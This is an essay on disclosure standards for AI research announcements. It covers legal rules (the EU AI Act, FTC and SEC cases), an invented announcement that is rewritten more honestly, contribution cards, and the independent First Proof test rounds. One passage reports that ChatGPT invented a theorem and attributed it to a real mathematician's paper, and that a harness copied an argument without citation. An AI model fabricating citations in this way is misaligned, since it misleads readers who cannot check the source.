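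*Nature* requires authors to state how readers can obtain any new code that is central to their conclusions, and to provide it to editors and reviewers on request. Its editors can make exceptions, and in May 2024 they published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, without the full code. Many scientists protested, and the company released the code for academic use that November. The journal also restricts when authors may discuss a forthcoming paper with reporters, but that rule doesn't cover how they describe the result.

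Compliance with the other standards is mostly voluntary. Many medical journals expect trial reports to follow the CONSORT guidelines, so an editor can send back a manuscript that doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues let authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a study. Outsiders can grade a company's report against STREAM, but the company can ignore the grade.

These rules apply only if there is a paper or a model document, and six of the fourteen prominent results compared earlier had neither. A laboratory that announces a result in social media posts does not have to complete any of the checklists, so no standard covers the least formal announcements, which most need one.

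Gertler and colleagues suggest two ways to make disclosure more common without a new law. Leaderboard organizers could refuse to list a score unless the developer describes the harness, and large customers could require the description before they buy. Both seem realistic, because ARC Prize already labels scores by harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* adds that organizers should test every model in one fixed harness, or test each in several and report how much the scores vary. Neither method would help with a one-off proof or a robot video, which have no leaderboard.

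### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed documentation requirements of any law discussed here, but the public sees little of what it requires. Article 53 applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the European Commission, these companies must draw up technical documentation for businesses that build on their models and give it to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. The only thing they must publish is a summary of their training content.

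| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information needed to build on the model (Annex XII) | Companies that use the model in their own products |
| Summary of training content | The public |

The first list, reproduced in *Annex XI* by the compliance firm Prighter, includes the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This last item is the closest the Act comes to requiring companies to disclose a reward. Companies must also describe where their training data came from and how they selected it. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, they must also describe their evaluation methods and results and, where relevant, explain how the software components fit together. Officials could learn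 a good deal from this documentation about what people designed, but they would have to keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is for companies that put the model into a product. The information helps them understand what the model can and cannot do, and they have no duty to make it public.

The EU AI Act's definitions leave out many of the systems discussed so far. OpenAI Five and the robot hand could each do only one task, so they would not count as general-purpose models. The Act also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. OpenAI's First Proof model was still in training when it produced its proofs, so the company could announce them before Article 53 required any documentation of the model.

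A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It includes a standard form for the technical documentation and encourages companies to consider publishing some of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined. Companies that sign the chapter on safety also send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies might describe the harness used in a safety test in such a report, but they have no reason to include the one used to finish a Pokémon game.

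The duties under Article 53 took effect on August 2, 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for missing or incorrect documentation. That is a much stronger penalty than a conference can impose, but it doesn't cover misleading headlines.

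Gertler and colleagues found no legal duty to keep a standard record of an agent's harness. The AI Act requires further documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Colorado requires developers to document automated systems that strongly influence important decisions about people, and South Korea and California have transparency laws for certain systems and companies. These laws could reveal some information about a harness, but none specifies what a harness description must contain.

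California's SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. A developer that falsely claimed its model could not help make a biological weapon might break this law, but one that falsely claimed its model had proved a theorem without help probably would not, because that claim is about ability rather than danger. The law shows that legislators can regulate the accuracy of AI announcements if they think the subject is important enough.

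### American law on deceptive claims

General laws against deception are the main legal limit on what an announcement can claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

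The same policy statement also warns that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. A company selling a product therefore can't rely on a later paragraph to correct a title that misleads buyers. Scientific readers are more forgiving, and many of OpenAI's defenders thought it was enough that the cube post named Kociemba's algorithm further down.

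Advertisers also need evidence for a claim before they make it. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC made the order final in early 2025. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises a model as working without expert help should have tested it that way first.

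Securities law gives investors similar protection, including investors in companies not listed on a stock exchange. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits a company from misstating an important fact or omitting one needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the ban on omissions, but a half-truth can.

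The distinction fits AI announcements well. If a company posts a proof and says only that it is correct, leaving out that experts gave the model hints would probably not be a half-truth, because the company has made no claim about who found the proof. If it adds that its model worked autonomously, the omission makes the statement misleading. Whether the company broke the law would then depend on other questions, such as whether the hints mattered to investors and whether the company knew it was misleading them.

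Two cases concern companies that presented human work as AI. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, which took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. But people had to step in for the vast majority of orders on the version that used Presto's own technology. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere helped with more than 70% of orders.

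Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the law again but imposed no fine. The order came about a year and a half after the misleading statements ended, so it did little for anyone who had already relied on them.

The allegations about Nate, a shopping app, were more serious. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases on other companies' websites. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil suit. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines had filled in the orders by hand. Saniger had raised more than $40 million. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in 2023, and prosecutors said its investors lost almost everything.

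Both companies allegedly made false statements about people doing the product's main job, and both had investors who could lose money as a result. Most of the announcements examined earlier are less clear-cut. OpenAI disclosed the cube solver in the post itself, was not selling a robot hand, and used "solve" in a way that some experts thought acceptable. A regulator would struggle to show that the wording changed what any customer bought. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it has little reason to pursue one over an exaggerated verb.

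European Union consumer law similarly prohibits companies from misleading the average consumer, including by leaving out information they need to decide on a purchase. A purely scientific claim would usually fall outside this rule too.

The legal risk grows as laboratories start to sell what they announce. A claim that a model solved five olympiad problems without tools may help sell subscriptions, and a company preparing to sell shares has to expect investors to read its blog. Household robots are the clearest example, because a buyer would want to know if a stranger will be looking through the robot's cameras and moving its hands. A company that sold such a robot as autonomous while people operated it would be in much the same position as Presto.

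## Writing a disclosure that outsiders can check

Few rules govern the wording of an announcement, so a laboratory that wants to describe its result fairly needs a procedure of its own. This one has six steps:

1. State the claim in one sentence.
2. List the engineered components, including any help that people gave during the run.
3. For each component, ask whether the claim would be false or much weaker without it.
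4. Mention the components that matter right beside the claim.
5. Give the number of attempts and failures, and the computing they used.
6. Link to the prompts, logs and code.

Before the run starts, developers have to prepare for the last two steps, because they can't reconstruct a log from memory. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the OpenAI researchers who prompted the company's model for First Proof did not keep clear records of the transcripts. That may be why OpenAI published simulated exchanges instead of the real ones. Publishing the method in advance, as Terence Tao has urged, is better still.

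### The claim and the list

The claim should be specific enough that someone could refute it. Nobody could refute "Our model has made a breakthrough in graph theory", but "Our model proved this conjecture without human help" would be false if the proof contained an error or somebody had helped. Words such as "autonomously" and "from scratch" need the most care, because the writer has to know what each one rules out.

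The list should cover all six kinds of component: the reward, the observations and actions, scripts, human data, the harness, and expert advice or selection. The writer should get this information from the people who ran the system, since a press officer may not know that somebody typed in a hint.

Some developers will object that such a list never ends, because every system has built-in structure. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that people usually supply the problem, the training data, the form of the inputs and outputs, and the measure of success even for a model that only makes predictions. A critic could extend the list to the programming language and the chips.

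The list needs to include only what people designed or supplied for the task, and the third step keeps most of that out of the announcement. The full list can go in a linked document. If the developers used nothing of a certain kind, they should write "none" rather than omit the entry, so that a critic with contrary evidence has a specific claim to refute.

### An invented announcement, before and after

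Suppose that a laboratory posts this about its system, Corvid:

> Corvid, our new AI, has autonomously solved the Harrow conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for 40 years. Starting from only the problem statement, it discovered a complete proof in nine hours.

The laboratory, the system and the conjecture are all invented. The proof is correct, but the laboratory's records show that people supplied a good deal:

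| Kind of component | What people supplied | What happened without it | Beside the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points in training for each intermediate result, as well as for a finished proof | A small model trained without these points proved as many test theorems | No |
| Observations and actions | A translation of the conjecture into Lean, the language Corvid works in | Corvid's own translation was equivalent | No |
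| Script | A conventional program that checked 1,204 graphs in the last step | The proof had a gap | Yes |
| Human data | 200,000 proofs written by people, none of them of this conjecture | Not tested | Only if the claim is "from nothing" |
| Harness | A program that made Corvid criticize and revise its drafts | No proof in 8 runs, compared with 2 proofs in 8 runs | Yes |
| Expert advice | A suggestion from a mathematician, Ines Okafor, to treat two types of graph separately | No proof in 40 runs, compared with 2 proofs in 8 runs | Yes |
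| Selection | A choice between two correct proofs | Either proof would have done | No |

The evidence that the suggestion mattered is fairly strong. If it had made no difference, and two of the 48 runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance that both would fall among the last eight is (8 × 7) / (48 × 47), or about 2.5%. The evidence that the harness mattered is much weaker, because the same calculation gives a chance of (8 × 7) / (16 × 15), or about 23%, that both successes would fall among the eight runs with the harness. Because it is unclear whether the harness mattered, the laboratory should disclose it.

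The phrase "starting from nothing but the problem statement" is false of a system that learned from 200,000 human proofs, and the easiest remedy is to delete it. "In nine hours" is misleading because one successful run took that long, while all 48 runs took about 410 hours.

A better announcement would be:

> Our AI system Corvid has proved the Harrow conjecture, with a key suggestion from the mathematician Ines Okafor. Corvid failed in 40 runs without the suggestion and succeeded in 2 of 8 with it. It worked in a harness that made it criticize and revise its drafts, and a conventional program checked the last 1,204 graphs. We tried 60 open problems in all and solved three. The 48 runs on the Harrow conjecture cost about $29,000. The full list of components, prompts, logs and code is available.

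The result is still impressive. Other laboratories can adapt the same form by filling in the words in italics:

> *System* *achieved this result*, with *the human help that mattered most*. It succeeded in *number* of *number* attempts. *Script or harness* did *this part of the work*. We tried *number* comparable tasks and succeeded at *number*. All attempts at this task cost about *amount*. We have published *the full list of components, prompts, logs and code*.

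For a robot video, each take counts as an attempt, and the form also needs a sentence saying whether anyone controlled the robot remotely.

Even a short post has room for these details, though lack of space is a common excuse for omitting them. The better version has fewer than 90 words, so it would fit in the first paragraph of any blog post. On social media, the laboratory could write: "Corvid proved the Harrow conjecture after a mathematician suggested how to split it up. The 40 runs before that had failed. We solved 3 of the 60 problems we tried." That takes fewer than 170 characters and omits the script and the harness, which is acceptable if a link leads to the longer version. When space is short, a post should keep the component whose removal would change the claim most.

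### Recording who did what

A list of components doesn't show when people stepped in. To record this, Feng and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team behind the Aletheia agent, proposed a short table called the Human-AI Interaction Card. It lists, in order, what people asked or contributed and what the system returned, and ends with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The team proposed it after consulting mathematicians, many of whom wanted more openness about the role of AI.

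They published three cards. The card for their paper on eigenweights records three exchanges. A person asked Aletheia to compute these constants for one family of mathematical groups, received a correct solution, and then asked about two more families. The card for a paper on independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two adjacent, describes a different division of labor in a few lines. Aletheia supplied an outline and the crucial ideas for the harder of two results, and the human mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

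A card for Corvid could be equally short:

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Staff | Gave Corvid the conjecture in Lean |
| Corvid | Found no proof in 40 runs |
| Ines Okafor | Suggested treating two types of graph separately |
| Corvid | Found two proofs in 8 runs, each leaving 1,204 graphs to check |
| Conventional program | Checked the graphs |
| Staff | Published the shorter proof |

The second row is an addition to Google's format. A card that leaves out failed attempts can make a long search look like a short conversation, and none of the three published cards includes any. The paper's text does mention some. For example, no model could at first solve the special case that led to the eigenweights paper.

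Feng and colleagues also proposed grading each result on two scales, inspired by the standard levels for self-driving cars. A letter gives the autonomy:

- H means that people produced the core mathematics and AI played a minor part.
- C means that people and AI both made essential contributions.
- A means that AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A number from 0 to 4 rates a result's mathematical significance. Level 0 results have negligible novelty, like a student exercise, and level 1 results are new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 results are publishable in a reputable journal. Level 3 results are major advances that would suit one of the five leading general journals, and level 4 results are landmark breakthroughs, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

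They graded their own work as follows:

| Result | Grade |
|---|---|
| Eigenweights | A2 |
| Independent sets | C2 |
| Generalization of Erdős problem 1051 | C2 |
| Arithmetic volumes | H2 |
| Decision processes | H2 |
| Erdős problem 1051 | A1 |
| Erdős problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 | A0 |

These grades are modest. Four of the six results with an A for autonomy have a 0 for significance, which readers would not learn from a headline about "autonomously solving open problems". Feng and colleagues also warned the public not to conclude from an A2 or C2 that AI had reached the level of human mathematicians.

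The letters are less informative than they look. A result can earn an A even if people posed the question, corrected minor errors and wrote the paper. Selection doesn't affect the grade either, so the Erdős solutions could earn an A even though people had picked them out of a much larger set of answers. Feng and colleagues gave two papers an H partly because the human authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves, which is hard for anyone else to judge. Corvid's proof would get a C, the same grade as a proof that a person had half written. A letter therefore works as a label beside the headline, and the card provides the evidence for it.

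The paper's view of what AI could do is out of date. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that success was rare and that, as far as they knew, no autonomous result had come close to level 3. On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a model whose training had begun only on August 28 had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis would presumably be a C4, since Levent Alpöge says both he and Claude contributed. The grading scheme still works because it has grades for such results.

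### Attempts, failures and cost

Feng and colleagues gave an unusually full account of Aletheia's failures on the Erdős problems. They ran that study in December 2025, partly because people tend to publicize only successes.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 | 30.3% |
| Answers that experts could mark right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
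| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct as Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| New, at least in part | 4 | 0.6% |

The experts could not grade 12 answers, for example because the question was too open-ended. They found 137 of the others fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid proofs but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often by taking an easy reading of an ambiguous sentence. Of the remaining 13, five identified published solutions, four rediscovered published solutions, two solved part of a problem, and two solved a whole problem for the first time.

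A company could have announced "63 correct solutions to open Erdős problems", and a proof checker would not have shown this to be false. It could also have claimed a success rate of 31.5% (63 of the 200 graded answers) or 1.9% (13 of all 700). Each figure is accurate, but readers need the whole table to see how they are related.

Listing every problem by name also makes mistakes easier to find. Feng and colleagues refer to four autonomous solutions but list five when naming them. The extra one is problem 935, which they classify as a rediscovery in their table.

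When OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens (the text the model processed and produced) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. He took the figure to be the cost of each problem, but it could also mean $2,000 for all ten, which is why a disclosure should state what a cost covers.

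The following month, OpenAI said it had many more results but gave no details. It approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group asked mathematicians how laboratories should release such results and received more than 600 replies.

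AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on September 29, 2026, recommends the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks for a proof that a mathematician fully understands. Its new recommendations are for proofs that nobody understands yet. For each of these, the laboratory should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and explain how it came to use AI on that problem. A laboratory that releases many results at once should also state how it chose the problems and how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

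AGMAI also asks laboratories to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Its recommendations are far more specific than most earlier proposals, but they can't be taken as the profession's view, because the replies came from people who chose to answer and AGMAI claims only "a clear plurality" in favor.

A week later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined what it had actually supplied:

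| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts | For ten results |
| Summarized reasoning | For the same ten |
| Time and cost | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| Failed problems | About 4,000 problems tried |
| Proofs in Lean where possible | Complete for 42% of the results |
| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, while it explores alternatives |

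The number of problems tried is the most valuable disclosure here. Readers can use it to calculate a rate of about 9%, well below the 45% that OpenAI announced earlier. OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%.

The published average time is less informative because it covers only the successful attempts. If the failed attempts took about as long, the company used around 12,000 hours in all, or 32 hours for each result. That would still not be long for an open problem, but it is more than ten times the published figure.

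OpenAI also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). If this is accurate, people gave very little help during those runs. But outsiders can read the prompts for only ten results, and "most" allows for exceptions. One exception is among the most important results in the collection, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI said did not come from its standard procedure. A column in the repository marking each result as standard or not would have let outsiders identify the exceptions.

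Companies may fear that disclosure penalizes candor, because a laboratory that admits to thousands of failures looks worse than a rival that doesn't mention its own. This fear is partly justified. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) discusses a rule at SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, that required authors to disclose their use of AI. Kretschmer considers the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and only a few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help reviewers. Honest authors did extra work for little benefit.

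This is a good argument for asking every laboratory the same specific questions, as AGMAI does. Candor may also hurt companies less than they expect. Leech and colleagues criticized OpenAI's release but still called its 372 results from 4,000 problems "insanely impressive". Willison's complaint about the August announcement, by contrast, was that it left out the failures. Two reactions can't settle the matter, but they suggest that expert readers notice when a company omits a number and don't necessarily hold a low success rate against it.

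### Prompts, logs and code

Mathematicians had asked for more openness before the autumn's results. A working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on June 2, 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by late August. The declaration asks researchers to include a section in their papers called "Tool and computational resource disclosure". It also asks them to try to find and credit the human work behind a result, and to say so if they can't do this satisfactorily.

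Alper and colleagues criticize companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper or the information experts need to evaluate them. They argue that these posts tend to exaggerate the importance of the tools and undervalue earlier human work. They ask mathematicians who collaborate with companies to meet at least the same standards as everyone else. In *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026), Jim Portegies, who convened the group, gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof system, which was announced in 2024, more than a year before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

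The declaration doesn't specify what form the disclosure section should take, which risks the vagueness that Kretschmer saw at SODA. Kretschmer's own essay opens with a better example. It names the AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks the system helped with, such as checking facts and recalling forgotten words, and states that a human did all the writing.

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that people who use AI agents should report their methods as experimental scientists do. They should state which agents they used, what training data and prompts the agents had, and when. Others could then adopt the method, and the record would help settle disputes over priority.

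Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to document their inspiration. Woit replied that the aim was to help mathematicians understand and deal with the new tools, not to reproduce each result.

Lean can check that a proof is correct regardless of how it was found, but it cannot check a company's claim that its system found the proof autonomously. Outsiders need a record of how the proof was found to check that claim. A company that finds this record too burdensome to publish can drop the autonomy claim.

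Some prompts and harnesses are probably trade secrets, but a laboratory can usually tell readers what they need to know without revealing them. For example, it can write "An automatic judge chose the best of 32 attempts" without explaining how the judge works. Companies also seem able to publish more than they usually do, since Google linked to the raw prompts and outputs for all three of its cards. If something must stay secret, the laboratory can use STREAM's independent-review procedure, or at least say what it is withholding. Writing "We do not disclose the number of attempts" is much better than silence, because readers then know not to assume that there was only one.

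AGMAI's most far-reaching request is that companies "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that other researchers cannot use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not agree. The company argued that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and science to develop tools for those fields, and said it was working to release the model responsibly.

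OpenAI has a point, since a developer needs to test what a model can do before releasing it. But the developer could wait to announce the results until others can use the model. If it announces them earlier, outsiders can't repeat the tests, even with complete prompts and logs.

### What outsiders can verify and what rests on trust

| Part of the disclosure | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| The proof | Check it by hand or with Lean |
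| Scripts and harness | Read and run the published code |
| Prompts and ablations | Repeat the runs, if the model is available |
| Cost of the published runs | Estimate it from complete logs and public prices |
| Reward and training data | Mostly trust the laboratory |
| Number of failed attempts | Trust the laboratory, unless someone else ran or observed the test |
| Absence of human advice | Trust the laboratory, unless someone else ran or observed the test |

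Checking even the first row takes some work. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after OpenAI released its October results, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for them. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs by then.

Logs can show some of how a system reached its result. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied its four rediscovered solutions from the published ones. But they acknowledged that the model might have learned a solution during training and reproduced it without attribution, which no log of the run would show.

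When a test is independent, readers don't have to rely on the developer for the number of failures. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), mathematicians tested several AI systems themselves on ten research problems, then published the solutions with referees' reports and logs. Readers know how many problems each system faced because the companies did not choose which results to report.

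Most laboratories will not have such a test for every announcement. Corvid's developers could instead ask an outside mathematician to read all 48 logs and name that person in the post. The mathematician could confirm that Okafor's suggestion is the only one in the logs, but could not rule out that someone gave the developers an idea in an unrecorded conversation.

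## Checking an announcement from outside

Unlike the outside mathematician in the invented Corvid case, most readers can't ask a laboratory for its complete logs. What they can check depends on their access. Anyone can compare the public documents. People who have the code or the trained network can rerun the system and remove parts of it. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, the best check is for somebody independent to run it.

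### With public documents only

A reader can start by comparing the headline claim with its versions in the post, the paper and the appendix. The claim usually gets narrower along the way, and the difference is often an engineered component. In the robot hand paper, for example, every full solve in the results table used sensors inside the cube.

Comparing a company's account with that of whoever ran the test also helps. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the model's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to a news report by EconoTimes (2026). The summary in ARC Prize's post begins with the 62.7% score from its standard harness.

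Some wording should make a reader suspicious. A number of successes means little without the number of attempts, and outsiders cannot retest a model identified only as "an internal frontier model." Passive verbs can hide who acted. Suppose a post contains the sentence "Candidate proofs were generated, and the most promising were developed further." The model presumably generated the proofs, but either the model or human experts could have picked the promising ones. If none of the documents settles this, the reader can ask the laboratory.

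Leech and colleagues used public documents to examine OpenAI's October release of mathematical results within four days. They worked out the success rate and noticed that the "reasoning traces" OpenAI supplied for ten proofs were only compressed summaries. They also found that OpenAI's change history listed repairs to 14 proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, quotes a warning from OpenAI's introductory file that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

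Comparing the post, the paper and the appendix can reveal contradictions and gaps, but it can't show that nobody helped the system, because all three may leave out the same hint.

### With the code or the trained network

DeepMind published neither the code nor the trained networks for AlphaZero, so outsiders who wanted to test its claims had to rebuild it from the papers. Researchers at Facebook did this for Go with ELF OpenGo, which they trained on about 2,000 graphics processors. It won all 20 games against top professionals. This confirmed that self-play, the rules and a tree search were enough for superhuman Go without any human games.

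Rebuilding the system also showed which details were missing. The Facebook team published a table comparing its settings with DeepMind's, with question marks where DeepMind's papers were unclear or omitted the setting. The 2017 AlphaZero paper did not explain how strongly the search should favor moves it had rarely tried, so the volunteers building a chess version, Leela Chess Zero, had to choose a setting themselves. DeepMind published the formula a year later.

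In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. This was in one way better evidence than AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish, because DeepMind had set the conditions of that match and chess programmers had objected to them. By 2019, though, the volunteers who developed Leela had changed AlphaZero's design. Leela's win supports the general method, but it doesn't show that the 2017 match was fair.

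Anyone who has a trained network can also switch off the search and play the move the network ranks highest. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 in this test. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means the stronger player should score about 91%. The drop supports Marcus's view that the search was vital. But the network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, so it had learned a great deal.

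Rerunning a language-model harness is cheaper than retraining AlphaZero, but published code may not be enough to check the original result, because the code sends requests to a company's model. If the company changes or withdraws that model, the rerun tests a different system.

### First Proof's second round

First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished research problems, let anyone take part in its first round. Its organizers therefore had no independent way to check whether people had helped the systems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). For the second round, in June 2026, they ran every system themselves. That round is the best example so far of how to check a claim about a closed system, and Abouzaid and Srivastava describe each step.

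Mathematicians supplied problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Before the test, they wrote down how new and difficult they thought each solution was.

The organizers tried the candidate problems on several commercial models, using a service that prevented the companies from keeping the data. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organizers chose. The final scores do not estimate how often AI can solve a typical research problem, because the organizers had made sure these problems were hard for AI. Gilbert adds in *First Proof, Second Proof* that contributors reworded their questions to get the best results from the models. This is a form of human help, but every system received the same wording.

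The organizers accepted four systems. Each had to use models available to the public, solve the problems in one shot with no further interaction, and finish within 24 hours. The organizers ran each harness on a new rented computer that its developers could not log in to. They published the harness code, the outputs and the logs on June 10. They describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

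About 30 expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, because the organizers had replaced the systems' names with random animal names. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors then rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor only if a referee would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to fix it without a second check.

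Counting the top two grades as passes, the editors' decisions give these results:

| System | Models used | Problems passed | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro, with some use of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro, with one prompt per problem | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
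| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Castelvecchi ranked the UCLA system second and OpenAI's third, but the two passed the same problems.

Those two systems are also the only ones that can be compared with the model held nearly constant. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the plain model and produced no additional passes. But the organizers ran each system only once, and another run of either could have gained or lost a problem by chance, so this result does not show that the harness was useless.

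ProofCouncil did better than the plain model, but the evidence that its harness was responsible is weak. Repeated OpenAI server errors left it without an answer to problem 6, so the two systems can be compared on nine problems. Their results differed on two of these, and ProofCouncil passed both. If each system were equally likely to be the one that passed when they differed, ProofCouncil would pass both one time in four. It also had help from other companies' models. Claude suggested a correct direction on problem 3, one of the two that only ProofCouncil passed (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, *ProofCouncil*, 2026).

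The organizers controlled human help only during the run. ProofCouncil's developers had tested it beforehand on 33 other problems, most of them from researchers. They used the researchers' comments to adjust its prompts and fix bugs, and raised the limit on rounds of revision from 10 to 200. This is ordinary engineering, and the developers could not have built in answers to First Proof's unpublished problems. But anyone claiming that ProofCouncil solved six problems "without human help" would need to specify that this means no help during the test.

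Expert referees also noticed human contributions that a log of prompts would not show. Several solutions to problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil's solution copied parts of the argument line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, without citing the paper. On problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, a citation that a less expert reader might have accepted.

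The rule that models had to be public excluded some of the systems that most needed checking. Castelvecchi noted that Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not take part. Moskowitz reported in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use. That is a good reason, but Scientific American reported that companies' internal efforts had far outperformed their public models in the February round, and laboratories base many of their most striking announcements on such efforts. An independent group could test unreleased models under the same conditions and report the results separately.

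### The third round

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in early October and announced the results on October 14 (First Proof, 2026). Its results page, *Third Batch* (First Proof, 2026), links to the solutions, code, logs and referees' reports.

| System | Main models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
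| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, while plain GPT-6 Astra cost $36. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the plain model, so adding a harness does not guarantee a better score. Each system was run only once, so these gaps could be partly due to luck.

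The referees could now give negative scores to wrong answers, so leaving a problem blank was sometimes the better choice. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a blank earns 0, a system should answer only when its probability of being right is above one half. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege left five problems blank, so Siege was correct on three of the five it attempted. The paper also reports that the two GPT-based harnesses and GPT-6 Astra had web search switched on, while Siege and Humanize did not. The scores therefore do not show how Claude and GPT compare under equal conditions.

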